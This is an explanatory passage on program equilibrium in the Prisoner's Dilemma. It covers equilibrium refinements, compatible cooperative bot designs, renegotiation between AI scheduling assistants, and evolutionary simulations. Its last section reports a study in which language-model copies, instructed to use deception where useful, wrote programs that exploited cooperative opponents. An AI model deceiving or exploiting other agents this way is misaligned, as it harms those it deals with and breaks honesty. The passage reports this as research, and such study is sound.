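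Game theorists narrow down equilibria with refinements, extra conditions that discard some Nash equilibria as implausible. Nobody appears to have proposed a refinement specifically for program games. Critch and colleagues argued in 2022 that game theory was poorly equipped to study program equilibria, because even the outcomes of single games were hard to understand.

The standard refinements are still easy to try by hand. The table shows the results for pairs of CliqueBots, DupocBots (which cooperate if they can prove, within a length limit, that the opponent cooperates) and DefectBots (which always defect). These results assume that all programs halt and can quote any text, and that DupocBot's proof-length limit is large.

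| Condition | Two CliqueBots | Two DupocBots | Two DefectBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other program does worse | yes | no | no |
| Neither program is weakly dominated | yes | yes | yes |
| Survives some distribution of rare mistakes | yes | yes | yes |
| Survives every distribution of rare mistakes | yes | no | no |
| Survives a rewriting of either program | no | if the proofs stay short enough | yes |

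### Strictness and rewriting

An equilibrium is strict if each player would get a lower payoff by switching to any other program. The equilibrium of two CliqueBots is strict, because any other text lowers a player's payoff by at least 2. The equilibrium of two DupocBots is not strict, because an unconditional cooperator also gets 3 against DupocBot. The equilibrium of two DefectBots is not strict either, because every program that defects against DefectBot gets the same payoff of 1.

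No strict equilibrium gives a player 1 or less, because that player could switch to some other text that always defects and get at least 1. Strictness therefore rules out mutual defection, however the players write their programs. But it doesn't favor equal outcomes, since a version of CliqueBot can still hold one player to 1.8 while the other gets 3.4.

Oddly, a strict equilibrium also requires each program to be sensitive to the other's wording. If player 1 adds a comment that leaves their program's moves unchanged, player 1's payoff must fall, which can happen only if player 2's program responds to the comment. The same sensitivity keeps mismatched CliqueBots from cooperating.

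One could instead require that the outcome stay the same when a player rewrites their program without changing its move against any opponent. Two CliqueBots fail this test. Player 1 can write a program that contains CliqueBot's text and cooperates only if the opponent's text matches it. This program makes the same moves as CliqueBot, but player 2's CliqueBot defects because the program's text differs from its own, so player 1 gets 0.

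Two ε-grounded FairBots meet this condition because they run each other's programs, so the wording doesn't matter. Two DupocBots meet it unless the rewriting makes the proof of cooperation too long to find. But two DefectBots also meet it, so the condition cannot exclude mutual defection.

### Removing weakly dominated programs

A program is weakly dominated if some other program does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. If programs can quote any text, no program is weakly dominated, so none can be removed on this ground. As with strict dominance, this is because every program, including DefectBot, does better than all others against an opponent that cooperates only with that program's exact text.

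In a small set, the same condition can be decisive. Applied repeatedly to the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, it leaves only DupocBot:

1. DupocBot weakly dominates TitForTatBot and CupodBot, and EBot weakly dominates DBot.
2. OBot did better than DupocBot only against TitForTatBot. With TitForTatBot gone, DupocBot weakly dominates OBot.
3. CooperateBot did better than DupocBot only against OBot, so it goes next.
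4. DefectBot and EBot did better than DupocBot only by exploiting CooperateBot, so they go last.

This assumes that DupocBot cannot find short enough proofs that DBot and EBot cooperate with it. If it can, the process stops after removing CupodBot and DBot, leaving six programs.

### Rare mistakes

Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfection in 1975 to account for players' mistakes. As *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) explains, the definition starts from altered games in which players choose every action with positive probability. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of at least one sequence of such games in which the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

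Suppose the opponent submits the intended program with probability 1 − η, and otherwise submits one drawn from some distribution over all programs. Because there are infinitely many programs, these mistakes cannot all be equally likely, so the result may depend on which ones are more common.

CliqueBot remains the best choice against an intended CliqueBot, whatever that distribution is, as long as η is at most 2/5. It gets 3 if there is no mistake and at least 1 if there is, so its expected payoff is at least 3 − 2η. Any other program gets at most 1 without a mistake and at most 4 with one, so its expected payoff is at most 1 + 3η.

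Whether DefectBot is the best response to an intended DefectBot depends on the distribution of mistakes. CliqueBot and DefectBot both get 1 against DefectBot, so which one does better depends on their payoffs against the programs submitted by mistake. It is better to submit CliqueBot if nearly all mistakes are CliqueBots, while DefectBot is best if nearly all mistakes are programs that cooperate only with DefectBot's text.

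The same trick works for any equilibrium in which each player submits a single program. Suppose at least two-thirds of the opponent's mistakes consist of submitting a program that cooperates only with the player's intended text. Then, when the opponent makes a mistake, the player's expected payoff is at least 2 from the intended program and at most 2 from any other. Perfection allows any distribution of mistakes, so it rules out none of these equilibria.

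A more natural distribution might favor short programs such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Other programs could then gain by exploiting it. For example, a selective program could defect if the opponent's text is CooperateBot's and otherwise follow DupocBot's rule. It would still cooperate with DupocBot. If the opponent submits CooperateBot with probability c and DupocBot otherwise, the selective program's expected payoff is 3 + c, while DupocBot's is 3. DefectBot, which always defects, has an expected payoff of 1 + 3c, which exceeds DupocBot's only if c is above 2/3.

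Exploiting CooperateBot can lower a player's payoff if the opponent makes a different mistake, such as submitting TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's action, so it cooperates with DupocBot and defects against the selective program. If the opponent submits TitForTatBot with probability t, the selective program's expected payoff is 3 + c − 2t. It does better than DupocBot only if CooperateBot is more than twice as likely as TitForTatBot.

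Two results on related games use mistakes to select efficient outcomes. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, lets players communicate before a single game and requires both their strategies and their mistakes to be computable. Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, study repeated games, where players can use the early rounds to signal that they intend to cooperate. Their result requires the mistakes to cover a large enough range of strategies.

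Both results concern common interest games, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not such a game, because each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

Players have less to coordinate on if programs with different designs can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld compared four such designs: DupocBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

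CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. An ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move, so if CIMCIC cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too. CIMCIC has to prove this implication, and the proof follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's text.

Oesterheld shows that all ten pairings of the four designs, including each with itself, lead to mutual cooperation. Every pairing is also an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 3 against any of the four. Here ε is again at most 2/3, and PrudentBot is the version modified to accept ε-grounded FairBots. Two players who each pick one of the four designs at random therefore get 3 each. If they picked from four versions of CliqueBot, they would get 1.5 each on average. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four designs.

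Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length. DupocBot and CIMCIC still cooperate if the limit is large. But whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy is an open question, and Duclaux and colleagues show that this question also affects PrudentBot's pairing with CIMCIC.

Compatibility also doesn't help players who want different outcomes. Suppose player 1's program cooperates 60% of the time with opponents that always cooperate and defects against all others. DupocBot cannot prove that this program will cooperate, so both programs defect.

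### When players cannot foresee each other's programs

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly expects the other's program. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé) drops this assumption and uses *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs about the other's program, even if those beliefs are wrong.

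In their example, two people each have an AI assistant that schedules a meeting between them:

| | Assistant 2: slot 1 | Assistant 2: slot 2 | Assistant 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit a program that chooses slot 1 if player 1's program is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. Player 1 then does best to submit "always slot 1". If player 2 expects the same of player 1, with the slots swapped, player 2 submits "always slot 2", and they never meet.

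Either player may do better by insisting even without being certain that the other's program will give way. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2's program gives way with probability b and is otherwise "always slot 2". Insisting on slot 1 then yields 3b on average and "always slot 2" yields 1, so insisting is better if b is above 1/3.

Programs can help here by replacing the outcome of their defaults with an agreed improvement, as in the previous section. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this renegotiation. For example, both programs could replace a missed meeting with slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

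The players still have to agree on the replacement. To make agreement easier, each program can name a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other.

In the scheduling game, each player can safely accept any outcome that gives the other exactly 1 and themselves at least 1. Lotteries between slots make intermediate payoffs possible, so player 1's set runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2's from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two sets share only (1, 1). Accepting these outcomes doesn't reward the other player for bargaining harder, because that player gets only 1, the least they could get in any efficient outcome.

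DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that players can guarantee themselves this minimum, the *Pareto meet minimum*, without agreeing on a particular improvement in advance. The result assumes that players are sure nobody will punish them for renegotiating or for accepting the extra outcomes. It also assumes that they accept those outcomes when doing so does not make them worse off. They must share the rule for picking an outcome from the overlap, but they have no conflict of interest over which rule to use.

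In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee doesn't help, because each player's guaranteed minimum is 0 and mutual defection already gives each of them 1. The minimum is this low because the outcome in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects gives player 1 a payoff of 0, yet it is efficient, since any change would hurt player 2. The same holds with the roles reversed. The programs could renegotiate from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but nothing guarantees that both players will accept this.

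Another approach is to coordinate before choosing programs. The forum post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that people who deploy AI agents need to coordinate on which agents they deploy. If the agents have private information, the people deploying them may also need to agree on prior probabilities for what that information is.

### Which equilibria populations reach

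In evolutionary models, successful strategies become more common. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, study players who can identify how an opponent will behave before they interact. Players are more likely to imitate existing strategies than to introduce new ones. According to the published version of the paper, the long-run outcome is efficient if players identify behavior perfectly. If they identify it imperfectly, the outcome is less than efficient but gets closer to efficiency as their information improves.

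The long-run outcome is unique if one strategy beats every other in pairwise contests. This condition is hard to satisfy because CliqueBot has many versions. In a population split equally between CliqueBot and DefectBot, CliqueBot's average payoff is 2 and DefectBot's is 1. But in a population split equally between two versions of CliqueBot, both average 2, so neither beats the other.

Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria of their eight-program Prisoner's Dilemma, including those in which players randomize over programs. They found 21 *extreme* equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others, and these fall into three groups. The payoffs below are 1 higher than in the paper, to match those used so far.

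| Extreme equilibria | What each player submits | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 11/18 | 5/2 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot 1/3 of the time | 0 | 1 |

In the cooperative group, a player can submit CooperateBot at most two-thirds of the time. If the player submits DupocBot the other third of the time, an opponent who defects gets (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3, the same as one who cooperates. If the player submitted CooperateBot more often, the opponent would get more by defecting. In every equilibrium in this group, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

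Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with random shares of the eight programs, to see which group a population would reach. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together. DupocBot survived in every population, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but a population can easily leave it. In a population of DefectBots with a small share d of DupocBots, a DefectBot gets 1 and a DupocBot averages 1 + 2d. DupocBot therefore spreads, although very slowly while it is rare.

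A single added program can block this. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 4 against it and DupocBot earns 1. When Duclaux and colleagues added DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. When they also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, all populations reached full cooperation again. The share was 95.9% with the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about proof lengths.

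These percentages depend on which programs the researchers included and how they drew the starting shares, so they do not measure how likely cooperation is among all possible programs. None of the programs randomizes or demands more than an equal share, so the experiment could not produce the outcome with payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8. It does show that cooperation can take over without anyone planning it, at least in these sets of programs.

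None of the sets includes CliqueBot either. In a population with a share x of CliqueBots and the rest DupocBots, the two programs defect against each other. CliqueBots average a payoff of 1 + 2x and DupocBots 3 − 2x, so whichever program starts with a majority takes over, and the population ends up cooperating either way.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let language models write the programs instead of choosing them by hand. They first tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

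In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches. Before each new match, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code while running. Each match was either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or ten moves of the Coin Game, where a player who takes a coin of the opponent's color gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. The researchers told each copy to maximize its score, to maximize it cooperatively, or to maximize it using deception where useful. They repeated the experiment ten times.

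All three types generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. Deceptive and purely score-maximizing models exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate a population, the score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting shares of each type.

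This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because the players could also cooperate through repetition. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and moved toward variants of tit for tat, which does not need to read the opponent's code. The simulated populations also consisted of three instructions to a model rather than fixed programs, so a stable population does not mean that no better program exists.

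A smaller experiment addressed CliqueBot's fragility more directly. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, and the two programs then played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout. But the instructions also suggested cooperating in the first round and falling back on tit for tat, so similarity may not have caused the cooperation. The experiment also didn't include a program designed to look similar and defect, the kind of deviation an equilibrium has to deter.
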